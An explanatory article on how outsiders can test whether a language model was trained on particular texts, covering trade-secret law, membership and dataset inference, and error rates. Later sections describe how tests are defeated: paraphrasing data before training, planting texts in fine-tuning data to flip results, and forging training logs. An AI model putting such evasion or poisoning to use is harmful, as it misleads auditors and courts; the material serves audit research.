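# Verifying claims about training data without disclosing the data

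## What is being claimed, and who has to be convinced

Training data is the text, images and other material from which an AI model learns. Companies that build large models mostly keep this data secret and publish at most a general description. Authors and news publishers want to know whether a company copied their work, a question at the centre of lawsuits such as *Getty Images v. Stability AI* and *New York Times v. OpenAI*. Regulators may want to know whether a company used private records or dangerous material. Customers may want to know whether the exam questions on which a model scored well were in its training data. Verifying a claim about training data means giving these outsiders good grounds to accept or reject it while keeping the data confidential.

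The developer trained the model and holds the data; cryptographers call it the prover. A claimant, usually a rights holder, says that the developer trained on its material. The verifier is whoever the evidence has to convince. A claimant may be certain but have nothing to show a judge, so Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, define a "training data proof" as evidence for a third party. Verifiers also differ in power. A judge can order a company to open its files, whereas a customer can only stop buying from it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that states building military AI may not believe each other at all. Such states also cannot compel each other's developers.

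Most of what follows uses one example, in which a publisher has 10,000 articles on its website and a developer has trained a language model on a secret corpus of a billion documents. Even if all the articles are in the corpus, they make up only one in 100,000 of its documents.

### How training works

A language model is a program that predicts text. Before training, the developer cleans the documents, for instance by removing duplicates, and splits them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the program handles as numbers. The model consists of weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers that usually start out random. The training program feeds in a batch of text, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how poorly the model predicted the text, and is low where the model gave a high probability to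 the token that actually came next. The program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would lower the loss on this batch. This is called an update step, and it is repeated for each batch. From time to time the program saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. After this long first stage, called pre-training, the developer usually fine-tunes the model on a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset.

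Choi and colleagues trained a small model of this kind, a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. They trained it for 18,000 steps with batches of 491,520 tokens, for a total of about 8.8 billion tokens, or about 71 per weight. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps.

The finished weights are therefore the initial weights plus a long sum of small changes, and every batch has changed the same numbers. They don't list the documents, just as a bank balance doesn't list the deposits. A verifier also can't rerun the training and compare the results, because a full rerun takes as much compute as the original and hardware noise makes two runs on the same data end in slightly different weights. The weights do retain a statistical trace of the data. A model tends to have a lower loss on text it trained on than on similar text that is new to it, and it can reproduce some passages word for word.

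### Four kinds of claim

An inclusion claim is a claim that particular data went into training. For example, the publisher may say that the developer trained on its article about a particular flood. If the developer answers that it used none of the 10,000 articles, it makes an exclusion claim. If it shows an auditor its billion documents and says that the model learned from nothing else, it makes an exhaustiveness claim. A property claim is about the data as a whole, for example that the developer held a licence for every document, or that every document passed a filter meant to remove instructions for growing pathogens.

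Even a claim that an article was in the training data should specify whether near-copies count. Newspapers reprint agency copy and bloggers quote at length, so the corpus may hold a near-copy instead of the article itself. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a model that trained on a near-copy counts as one that did not train on the original, and observe that most research leaves this unsettled. The question matters in practice because *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that statistical tests often mistake a similar but unused item for the training item itself. A publisher that wants payment for its prose may not care where the developer got it, but a complaint that the developer's software bypassed a paywall depends on how the text was obtained.

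One good piece of evidence can settle an inclusion claim, such as a training record that shows the article in a certain batch, or a long passage that the model reproduces word for word. An exclusion claim can't be settled this way. A verifier who looks for traces of the article and finds none has learned little, since a document that appeared in training once among a billion others may have left a trace too faint to detect. If the verifier had a complete list of the training data, they could look the article up, at least to rule out exact copies. But they would need to know that the list was complete, so the exclusion claim depends on an exhaustiveness claim.

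Exhaustiveness is hard to verify because a verifier cannot test for documents it does not know of, and better statistics will not change that. Choi and colleagues found that their test for traces of declared documents did not detect secret additions. Repeating a stretch of the training run did expose additions in that stretch, but a verifier can realistically repeat only a few. If the run has 1,000 stretches, all the publisher's articles went into one of them, and the verifier repeats ten at random, it has a 1 percent chance of picking the right one. Choi and colleagues accept that any check using much less computation than the whole run will almost certainly miss a difference of a few documents, and they list copyright violations among the things their method cannot yet detect.

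Property claims vary in how hard they are to verify. A developer can show that its corpus contains at least a million French documents by producing a million of them. The claim "We had a licence for everything" covers every document, including hidden ones, so verifying it requires showing that no documents have been left out. It also depends on facts that are not in the data, such as whether the person who sold the licence had the right to sell it.

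### Why developers withhold the data

The usual legal ground for withholding training data is trade secrecy. Under the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), almost any form of information, including a compilation, can be a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must also have independent economic value because other people, who could profit from it, do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) requires that the information is secret, that it has commercial value because it is secret, and that the person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Under the Directive, the precise selection and arrangement of the parts can be the secret, so a corpus made up entirely of public web pages could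 qualify if people in the trade do not know which pages it contains.

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) is a good example of the commercial argument. xAI, which makes the Grok models, asked a federal court to suspend a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It claimed that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. It argued that rivals who learned its sources would immediately acquire any data they lacked. To show that it protects this information, it cited confidentiality terms for all employees and access rights that depend on an employee's role and expire when the project ends.

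In March 2026, a judge denied xAI's bid to block California's AI training data law. He accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets but found xAI's account too general and abstract (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). xAI had conceded that the datasets of many AI companies overlap. It had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). An appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision by 28 November (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). For now, at least in the court that denied the bid, a developer that wants trade secret protection has to say exactly what is secret about its data and why the secret is valuable.

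American trade secret law does not count reverse engineering as an improper means of learning a secret. In the EU, anyone may lawfully observe, study or test a publicly available product, according to a summary of the directive by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. So a publisher does not steal a trade secret merely by querying a public model and learning something about the corpus, though doing so may breach the developer's terms of service.

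Some reasons for withholding training data have little to do with competitors. A licence for a newspaper archive may forbid the developer to share the text, or even to reveal the terms of the deal. A corpus from the open web will contain names, addresses and health details of people who never agreed to be in it, and giving an auditor a copy creates another place from which those details can leak.

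A list of sources may also identify future plaintiffs. That is a strong motive for keeping the list secret, but it does not make it a trade secret. Both legal definitions concern the value that information has because others do not know it, such as a lead over competitors, and a wish to avoid paying damages does not by itself meet them. If a list is both a trade secret and evidence in a lawsuit, a court can issue a protective order limiting who may see it and what they may do with it.

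### What the verifier can see

How much a verifier can establish depends first of all on what it has in its hands. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, a scheme for certifying a training run while it happens, compare what a developer discloses when it publishes everything, when it publishes the weights, and when it offers only an API, the interface through which customers send a model questions. An API discloses nothing in their comparison except the ability to query the model. A finer scale is useful for disputes:

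| The verifier has | It can | It still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| API only | Put questions and read the answers | Any direct measure of loss |
| Token probabilities | Compute the model's loss on any text it chooses | The model's inner workings |
| Weights | Also examine the model's internal signals and experiment on a copy | The data and the history of the run |
| Training transcript | Compare declared data with checkpoints and repeat parts of the run | Certainty that nothing is missing from the record |
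| The data itself | Search for any document | Proof that this data produced this model |

A training transcript records a run's data order, settings, random seeds and saved checkpoints. Choi and colleagues also include the data. The last row of the table matters more than it may seem to, because a developer could remove the publisher's articles from a folder a week before opening it for inspection. Even the most thorough search of that folder would not show what the model was trained on, so the verifier needs some link between the folder and the weights. The size of the data is a further obstacle. The law firm Sterne Kessler remarks that developers can hardly "hand over" such data in a form people can review; a reader who gave each of the billion documents one second would need almost 32 years.

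Access to the data can be partial. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) distinguishes published information about a dataset from membership access, which lets an outsider ask whether given items are in it, and from subset access, which lets them see part of it. A regulator could use membership access to check whether the sources are as varied as the developer says. More access does not always bring certainty. The test in *idSCD* (2026) needs the full weights, but the paper presents its results as statistical evidence, not definitive proof, that a developer used a dataset.

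### Errors and what they cost

A statistical test can go wrong in two ways. It can mark an article as training data when the developer never used it, a false positive, or it can pass over an article that the developer did use, a missed case. Zhang and colleagues put this formally. The test computes a score T(f, x) for a model f and a text x, and reports "used" if the score falls in some region S:

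False positive rate = Pr[ T(f, x) ∈ S, given that f trained without x ]

True positive rate = Pr[ T(f, x) ∈ S, given that f trained with x ]

The share of missed cases is one minus the true positive rate. The probability in the first line is taken over the randomness of training. Measuring it directly would require training the model many times without the article and counting how often the test still returned "used". An outsider who knows neither the rest of the data nor the training procedure cannot do this for a commercial model, and it would be very expensive even for the developer.

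After a false positive, the developer may have to pay damages for something it did not do, or be ordered to open its files. A false positive can also hurt the claimant. Rezaei and Liu imagine an auditor who presents a test result in court and loses credibility when the accused company shows that the same test also flags similar items it never used. A false negative leaves the publisher unpaid or, in a safety matter, leaves a regulator unaware that a model was trained on material its developer had promised to keep out.

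Researchers often sum up a test in one number, the AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random training text above a random non-training text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. This number can mislead badly. A test that recognises a tenth of the training texts with certainty and gives no information about the rest has an AUC of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, which is close to guessing. Yet if the developer used all 10,000 articles, the test would identify 1,000 of them with practically no false accusations. A test with an AUC of 0.75 can catch far fewer. If its scores for used and unused texts form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and the verifier sets the threshold so that only one unused text in a thousand crosses it, the test catches about 1.6 percent of the used texts, or some 160 articles. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) therefore argued in *Membership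 Inference Attacks From First Principles* that researchers should judge a test by its true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, 0.1 percent or less, and found that most earlier tests did poorly by that measure.

When a developer claims that it did not use certain data, what matters is the share of cases the test misses, not how often it makes false accusations. Suppose the developer offers a negative result from the bell-curve test as evidence that it did not use a certain article. The test would come out negative 99.9 percent of the time if the developer had not used the article and 98.4 percent of the time if it had, so the result is almost no evidence. A test designed to avoid false accusations will usually miss a large share of cases.

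### Cooperation and resistance

A developer that wants to prove a claim about its training data can prepare by saving its random seeds, data order and checkpoints during training, which is nearly all that Choi and colleagues ask of it. It can also publish a commitment, a short value that fixes the dataset so that nobody can alter it later without detection. If the developer resists, the publisher has only the API and whatever a court or statute can force the developer to disclose.

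A trainer that cooperates may still lie, though. Choi and colleagues design their checks against what cryptographers call a covert adversary, a party that appears to follow the procedure and lies only if it expects not to be caught. Liu and Sharma assume a more powerful adversary, a trainer that controls the training script, data pipeline, memory and storage, and may collude with the program that writes the proof. But they assume the trainer cannot break standard cryptography or, in the practical version of their system, tamper with a small disguised program that signs the records.

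The developer must also trust the verifier to keep its information safe. In Choi and colleagues' scheme, the verifier receives the data, the weights and the code, and Choi and colleagues leave the problem of hiding these from the verifier to later work. Even a willing developer cannot supply the original checkpoints and data order after the publisher has sued if it didn't save them during training.

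## Judging from a model's behaviour whether it saw a particular text

A publisher can still question the model if its opponent refuses to cooperate. Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data. According to Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, the idea began in research on genetic privacy in 2008 and reached neural networks some years later. In 2017 Reza Shokri and colleagues trained "shadow models" to imitate a target model. They knew what each shadow model had trained on, so they could teach a classifier to tell outputs for items used in training from outputs for unused ones.

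Researchers first studied these tests as a threat to privacy, so they call them attacks. Someone who can tell that a patient's record was used to train a model of a certain disease has learned something about the patient. In a copyright dispute, the claimant is the attacker in this sense.

### From a loss to a verdict

The simplest test uses only the loss. For a text x of n tokens, the loss is the average surprise of the model at each token, given the tokens before it:

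L(x) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token j, given tokens 1 to j−1)

The test classifies a text x as used in training if the model's loss on it, L(x), falls below a threshold. This can give wrong results because some texts are easy for any model to predict and others are hard. A weather report made of stock phrases will have a low loss even if the developer never used it, and a difficult poem may have a high loss even if the developer did.

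Several tests try to correct for this difficulty using nothing but the text and the model. Zlib, which takes its name from a common file-compression program, divides the loss by the compressed size of the text:

Zlib(x) = L(x) / (size of x after compression)

Repetitive text has a low loss in any model, but it also compresses to a small size, which raises its score and offsets the low loss. As with the plain loss, a low score suggests that the model was trained on the text.

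Min-K% ignores the easy tokens altogether. It takes the K percent of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, often 20 percent, and averages their log-probabilities:

Min-K%(x) = average of log p(token j, given tokens 1 to j−1) over the K percent least likely tokens

Most words in an article about a flood are easy to guess, but the name of a minor official or the exact height of the water is hard to guess. If a model gives even these words a fairly high probability, it may have trained on the article.

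A better correction would compare the loss with what it would have been if the developer had left the text out. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, estimates this by training reference models, which are models similar to the target. Half of them train on data that includes x and half on data that doesn't. The tester computes the loss on x in every reference model, fits one bell curve to the losses from each half, and reads off how probable the target's loss is under each curve:

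LiRA(x) = p_in(L(x)) / p_out(L(x))

Suppose the loss on the flood article averages 2.0 in reference models that trained on it and 2.2 in those that didn't, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the target's loss is 2.05, the likelihood ratio is about 2.7, which favours the conclusion that the target trained on the article. If the standard deviation were 0.5, the same loss would give a ratio of 1.04, which is almost no evidence. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how large the effect of one text is compared with the ordinary variation between training runs.

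To train reference models, a publisher needs data like the developer's and a great deal of computing power. Even the simpler tests need token probabilities. If the API returns only text, a claimant can use the method of Hallinan and colleagues. The claimant gives the model the opening of a document, samples many continuations, and measures how much of the real continuation appears in them in runs of several words. With GPT-3.5, this method gave an AUC of up to 0.64 on a set of Wikipedia excerpts, compared with 0.55 for an earlier text-only method. More recent models such as GPT-4o were harder to test.

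### How well the tests work

To measure a test's accuracy, researchers need a model with public training data and a set of unused texts that closely resemble the training texts. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2, a family of fully open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They took unused texts from the same sources as the training data and discarded any that had 20 percent or more of their 13-token sequences in the training corpus. Where the OLMo developers had applied a quality cut-off, the researchers chose unused texts just below it and training texts just above it. A search program then selected training texts that matched the unused ones in vocabulary, length and, where known, date.

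To check the match, they trained a classifier on the words of the texts alone. Its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.52 for every kind of text, practically no better than chance. If a membership test succeeds on these texts, its success should therefore come from the model.

Shi and colleagues tried 15 unsupervised tests, which need no labelled examples, and three supervised ones, which learn from texts already labelled as used or unused. The best test of each kind had an average AUC of only 0.68. The best unsupervised test was Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest. Min-K% reached 0.66 and plain loss 0.65, and the average over all 15 unsupervised tests was 0.58. The best supervised test fell to 0.61 on kinds of text missing from its labelled examples. Larger models were somewhat easier to test, but the gain nearly stopped at 13 billion weights.

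The results varied greatly with the kind of text. The following figures are averages over the better tests, those with an overall AUC of at least 0.60:

| Kind of text | AUC |
|---|---|
| Curated maths problems, three sets | 0.74, 0.88 and 0.90 |
| Computer code, Java and Python | 0.64 and 0.59 |
| General web pages | 0.62 |
| Questions and answers from Stack Exchange, two sets | 0.61 and 0.61 |
| Instruction and chat data, two sets | 0.59 and 0.62 |
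| Web pages about mathematics | 0.57 |
| Academic papers | 0.50 |
| Examples of preferred and rejected answers | 0.50 |

A customer who suspects that a developer trained on exam questions is therefore in a better position than a newspaper that suspects its articles were used. In the newer OLMo 3 models, the best tests recognised one of the maths sets with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00. The table does not include news articles, but general web pages are probably the closest match, and on those the tests were not much better than guessing. Repetition did not explain the difference between kinds of text. The web pages appeared in the training corpus nine times each on average. Items in the hardest to detect of the three maths sets appeared 1.5 times on average, but that set still had a higher AUC than the web pages.

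Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, examined whether these tests do poorly only because they lack reference models. They trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion weights on web text, then ran LiRA with 128 reference models for each target. Under normal conditions, with one pass through the data and about 20 tokens per weight, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Going from 128 to 256 reference models improved the AUC by only 0.2 percent.

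The tests worked better when a model had trained on the same texts repeatedly. Hayes and colleagues halved one small model's dataset and trained the model on the remaining half twice, which raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. With ten passes, the AUC for another model rose from 0.573 to 0.797. Few developers would train a large model on its whole corpus repeatedly, but a popular article may appear in the corpus many times.

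Individual verdicts were much less stable than these averages suggest. For many training texts, LiRA had close to a 50% chance of recognising them, and the verdict could change with the random seed that set the order of the batches. Even among the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 287 were not in the model's training data, so an expert who testified that a particular one was could easily have been wrong.

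Training on a text can affect a model even when a test result is weak. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of OLMo 2, measured this effect and found that the common test statistics largely fail to recover it. Works that appeared four to eight times in the data became testable. After the researchers repeated the official post-training procedure, which follows the main stage of training, 89 percent of the effect remained.

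Fine-tuning leaves a much stronger trace, because the dataset is smaller and the developer often trains on it several times. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) compares the fine-tuned model with the version from before fine-tuning. The test uses only the positions where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong, and checks whether fine-tuning still made the correct token more probable. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, it identified 66.3 percent of the training texts for a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 and 46.7 percent for the larger Llama-2-7B.

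The method of fine-tuning affects detection as much as the data does. On one set of news texts, the same test detected 82.6 percent of the texts used when fine-tuning adjusted all of GPT-2's weights, but only 1.5 percent under LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. A claimant who suspects that a model was fine-tuned on its archive may therefore have a usable test, provided that the earlier version of the model is available and the developer did not use a method that makes the texts hard to detect.

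### What a flag is worth

If the scores of used and unused texts form two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.68 corresponds to a hit rate of about 5 percent at a false positive rate of 1 percent. Suppose the publisher runs such a test on 1,000 articles, and that the developer used 100 of them:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 used articles | 5 | 95 |
| 900 unused articles | 9 | 891 |

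The publisher gets 14 flags, of which 5 are right and 9 are wrong. A flag is therefore right only 36 percent of the time, not 99 percent, even though the false positive rate is 1 percent. There are so many unused articles that even a small error rate among them produces more wrong flags than right ones.

The share of flags that are correct depends on how many of the articles the developer used, which is what the parties dispute. If the developer had used 900 of the 1,000, the same test would produce 45 correct flags and one wrong one. If it had used none, the test would still flag about ten. The total of 14 flags is also weak evidence, because if the developer had used none of the articles and the errors were independent, a test with this error rate would still flag 14 or more about 13 percent of the time.

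The same arithmetic applies to the experiment by Hayes and colleagues. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 713 were training texts, but so were half of all the texts in the pool. If only one text in ten had been, about 22 percent of the texts flagged at the same threshold would have been training texts.

### Why the error rate is unknown

In a real dispute, the publisher would not know that the false positive rate was 1 percent, since it cannot retrain the developer's model many times without the article. Zhang and colleagues conclude that membership inference cannot prove that a commercial model trained on a given text. They imagine that the developer collects the article, then tosses a coin to decide whether to remove it before training. To prove its claim, the publisher must reject the null hypothesis that the developer removed the article. Without models trained under that hypothesis,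 the publisher cannot show that the loss it observes is unusual.

The usual substitute is to run the test on other texts that the developer is known not to have used and count how many it flags. This varies the text and keeps the model fixed, whereas the false positive rate is defined by keeping the text fixed and varying the training run. Zhang and colleagues show the difference with what they call a "bad" model. Suppose that models trained without the article have, by chance, a loss on it of 0 half of the time and 1 the other half. On every other unused text, their loss is always 1. A test that reports "used" whenever the loss is below 0.5 will give a false positive for the article in half of those training runs. But it will never flag the other unused texts, so the publisher will report a false positive rate of zero.

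This example is deliberately extreme, and real losses do not behave like coin tosses. But it shows that one cannot tell from a single trained model how it might have turned out on another run. Hayes and colleagues measured instability in single verdicts, which suggests that the concern has some practical relevance.

The choice of unused texts can also bias the comparison. A publisher can be fairly sure that a model did not train on articles published after its cutoff, the date when the developer stopped collecting data. But these articles mention new people and events and may differ from older ones in subject and style. If the model has a higher loss on them than on older articles, it may be only because they are newer.

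Shi and colleagues measured the effect of such mismatches by replacing their matched training texts with randomly chosen ones from the same sources. The AUC of individual tests rose or fell unpredictably, by up to 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, the mismatch raised the AUC of the plain loss by 0.29 and lowered that of Zlib by 0.31. An expert who chooses a poor comparison group can therefore make a useless test look good or a useful one look bad, even unintentionally.

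This also casts doubt on many published successes. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrects the loss for how uncertain the model was at each token, and reports average gains of up to 3.5 percent in AUC over earlier tests. Two of its test sets, WikiMIA and StackMIA, compare texts from before 2017 with texts from after 2023. Hallinan and colleagues also used WikiMIA and acknowledge that the difference in dates may distort the results. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) had already found that tests on large pre-trained models often barely beat guessing once the comparison was fair.

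Comparing texts from a narrower range of dates around the cutoff reduces the mismatch. Matthieu Meeus and colleagues compared scientific papers from the month before a model's cutoff with papers from the month after, and simple classifiers could not tell the two groups apart. Zhang and colleagues object that such a comparison supports claims only about texts from the last weeks before the cutoff. The developer may also have last copied that source a year before the cutoff, so that the corpus contains none of the tested texts even if it contains everything older. Stated cutoff dates are also unreliable. OpenAI, for example, has acknowledged that its training data may include some later material.

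Other researchers have tried to control the errors statistically. In *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) offer a procedure that can be added to existing tests and limits the expected share of flags that are wrong. In the example of the 1,000 articles, that share was 9 in 14. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a method meant to identify a set of training texts while controlling the risk of false identifications.

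Such guarantees would address the base-rate problem and could be useful to a publisher with a large archive. They do not fully answer Zhang and colleagues' objection, because a limit on errors across a batch of texts does not establish how likely an error is for one particular article. If the procedure also uses a sample of unused texts to set its threshold, that sample has to resemble the suspected texts, which brings back the comparison-group problem.

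With the developer's help, an expert could in principle retrain the model without the article and measure the test's false positive rate. But the expert would need the training data to do this, and could simply search it for the article instead. Zhang and colleagues do accept some other kinds of evidence, including random markers placed in a text before publication and long passages that the model reproduces word for word.

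### When the other side fights back

The experiments described so far assume that nobody is trying to mislead the test, but in a lawsuit at least one party has a reason to. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) describe a dispute involving a prosecutor, an accused and a judge. The prosecutor presents a text and a test score from the model. The accused, who trained the model, may have reworded the text before training. The judge cannot see the training data, but must set a threshold for the score and decide. Ertan and colleagues argue that a test is reliable enough here only if its score barely changes when the text is reworded without changing its meaning.

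They then fine-tuned a model with 3 billion weights on five collections of text, once in the original wording and once in paraphrase, and ran nine tests using the original texts. One of the nine was a control that looked only at the words and never queried the model. These are the results under LoRA fine-tuning for the strongest test, which compares the model's loss with that of another model:

| Collection | AUC, original wording | AUC, paraphrase | Hits at 1% false positives, original wording | Hits at 1% false positives, paraphrase |
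|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers (arXiv) | 0.842 | 0.693 | 20.0% | 7.7% |
| Wikipedia | 0.903 | 0.752 | 16.4% | 7.3% |
| Web pages | 0.916 | 0.681 | 18.5% | 3.4% |
| Hacker News | 0.894 | 0.727 | 12.2% | 3.2% |
| Medical papers (PubMed) | 0.857 | 0.674 | 19.0% | 7.2% |

Across the eight tests that query the model, the average AUC fell from 0.66–0.69 to 0.56–0.60, and the average hit rate at a 1 percent false positive rate fell from 4–6 percent to 2–3 percent. More drastic rewriting brought most results close to guessing. The models had still learned the content. On questions about the texts, those trained on paraphrases scored 52.8 on average, compared with 49.5 for those trained on the originals and 47.8 for the model without fine-tuning.

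When Ertan and colleagues adjusted all the weights, the AUC stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 even after rewording, so paraphrasing hid only part of the signal. They respond that a judge needs a stable threshold, and rewording shifts the scores enough to make any threshold unreliable. The study covers only fine-tuned models, but the signal from pre-training is usually weaker, so there would be less to hide. A developer would still have to copy the articles to paraphrase them, and that copying may leave records. The researchers point out that the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) relied on documents and admissions, without any technical analysis of the model.

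Outsiders can also manipulate these tests. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) considers an honest developer that collects text from the open web. A disgruntled author could publish texts there that cause a test to indicate wrongly that the developer used a novel, even if none of the texts is close to the novel by an agreed measure of similarity. Other planted texts could cause a test to miss material that the developer did use.

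Mangaokar and colleagues tried this attack on models with up to 12 billion weights, planting texts in the fine-tuning data. In one experiment, the AUC of the best test fell from 0.647 to 0.089. An AUC that far below 0.5 means that the test usually ranks unused texts above used ones. A method that pools evidence from a whole collection also failed. They also prove that when planted texts can closely imitate the effect of genuine ones, a test that separates used from unused texts well under normal conditions must do correspondingly badly under attack. They did not test pre-training, where an outsider would have to influence a far larger corpus.

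A developer can also dispute a correct result. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, propose a "proof of repudiation", a training log that leads to almost the same model without the disputed item. To make one, the developer replaces the batches that contained the item with others that change the weights in nearly the same way. Anyone can check the log by repeating its steps. The researchers produced valid logs for at least 98.8 percent of the training images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8 percent of those in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

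The method failed for unusual images, whose effect on the weights is hard to imitate. It also proves less than its name implies. Kong and colleagues built these logs for images that the models had trained on, so such a log cannot show that a developer did not use an item. It shows only that the same weights could have come from other data, which may be enough to raise doubt about a test based on those weights. Kong and colleagues did not show that the technique is practical for a large language model.

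An accused developer can also discredit the test without forging a log, by showing that it wrongly flags unused items that resemble the training data. Rezaei and Liu imagine this happening in court. In their experiments on image models, the false positive rate on such items was up to several thousand times higher than on the dataset as a whole. They compare this with firearm identification, where examiners match ammunition to guns. Examiners made false matches 0.02 percent of the time in studies where the right gun was always among the samples, and 1.5 percent of the time in a study where this was not guaranteed. Rezaei and Liu would use membership inference to decide where investigators should look for further evidence, but would not let a prosecution rely on it the way it might rely on a DNA match.

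## Testing whole collections, document order and planted markers

A publisher with 10,000 articles can test whether the developer used the collection without reaching a verdict on each article. This method, called dataset inference, pools thousands of signals that are each weak evidence alone. The tester scores every item in the suspect set and a set of similar items from the same source that the developer cannot have used. A statistical test then shows whether the two average scores differ by more than chance would explain.

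### How weak signals add up

Suppose that training on an article lowers its score by a tenth of a standard deviation, the ordinary spread of scores among articles. For single articles such a test is nearly useless, with an AUC of 0.53. But an average of many scores varies much less than one score does. If the publisher compares n suspect articles with n unused ones, the difference between the two averages varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(2/n), in the same units. The expected difference, divided by this chance variation, is

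z = 0.1 / √(2/n) = 0.1 × √(n/2)

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the developer used none of the articles and the two sets are otherwise alike.

| Articles in each set | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 0.013 |
| 5,000 | 5.0 | 3 in 10 million |
| 10,000 | 7.1 | less than 1 in a trillion |

This assumes that the developer used the whole suspect set. If it used only a tenth of the articles, the difference between the averages shrinks to a tenth, and the publisher needs 100 times as many articles to reach the same z.

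Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, applied the method to language models. They compute 52 membership scores for each text, many of them variants of one another, because no single score works on every kind of text. They fit a linear model on half of the suspect texts and half of the unused ones to determine how to weight the scores. They then apply the model to the other halves, up to 1,000 texts each, and compare the results with a t-test.

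They tried this on the Pythia models, whose training corpus, the Pile, is public and comes with texts the developers kept out of training. For all 20 parts of the Pile, the p-value for training texts against unused texts was below 0.1, and often below 10⁻³⁰. When they compared two sets of unused texts, the p-value never fell below 0.1. That threshold is too lenient for a court, because one innocent developer in ten would be accused, but many of the results would have met a far stricter one. For more than half of the collections, the test needed only about 100 texts.

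*Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (Proboszcz, Korszun et al., 2025) reports the same pattern for audio models. Tests on single recordings performed close to chance for three of the four models. Pooled tests reached a p-value of 0.01 with 300 recordings for two of these models and 900 for the third. The fourth model, trained on only 46,000 clips, needed 20 recordings. The researchers note that a media company may own 900 recordings, but most individual artists do not.

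These tests need the model's loss or similar measurements. *Hey, That's My Data!* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only output text, provided that the company lets customers fine-tune its model. The tester fine-tunes the model on part of the suspect collection and measures how much its continuations of the remaining texts change. The change tends to be larger if the model has already trained on the collection. For GPT-3.5, the p-value was 0.00006 for books known to be in its training data and 0.71 for books known not to be. But the tester still has to compare the change with the change for a collection that the model has not trained on.

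### Why the unused set is the weak point

The calculation above can give an equally small p-value when the difference has nothing to do with training. The unused articles might be slightly harder to predict because they are newer or less polished. If this shifts their average by a tenth of a standard deviation, 5,000 articles in each set will again give a p-value of 3 in 10 million, even if the developer trained on none of the disputed articles. A larger collection would lower the p-value further and make the false accusation more convincing.

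Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, showed how easily this happens. They collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, shuffled them, and fine-tuned a model on 450. They then ran dataset inference on posts the model had not seen, using other unseen posts as the unused set. The test gave a false positive in all five versions of the experiment, with p-values of 0.002 or less. A classifier given only the texts could barely tell the two sets apart (AUC 0.52 to 0.59).

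The posts differed in subject, and the researchers had cut 5 to 25 passages from each. Passages from the same post share its vocabulary, which violates the t-test's assumption that samples are independent. An author could also exploit the weakness by submitting unused texts that differ from the published ones.

Often no suitable unused set exists. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) points out that the source of a collection may no longer be available, so nobody can draw further samples from it. A novelist who has died, for example, cannot supply new chapters. If a suitable set does exist, it must stay private, because a developer that obtains it can train on it and spoil it for later tests.

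Maini and colleagues suggest that authors use unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that a final version is usually more complete and better written than its drafts, so a model may find it easier to predict without having seen it. They also raise the deeper problem that publication changes what other people write, which remains a problem even if the published version is no better than the alternatives.

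In their example, J.K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random from a list on which "Leo Osborne" is as likely as "Harry Potter". A developer then removes every excerpt of the novels from its training data. Its model will still assign the Harry Potter version a much higher probability than the same text with the other name, because it has trained on encyclopedia entries, reviews and fan fiction about Harry Potter. A fair comparison would need a world in which Rowling published the other version and everyone else wrote about Leo Osborne. The same problem affects a news article that other outlets quote and summarise.

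### Manufacturing the unused set

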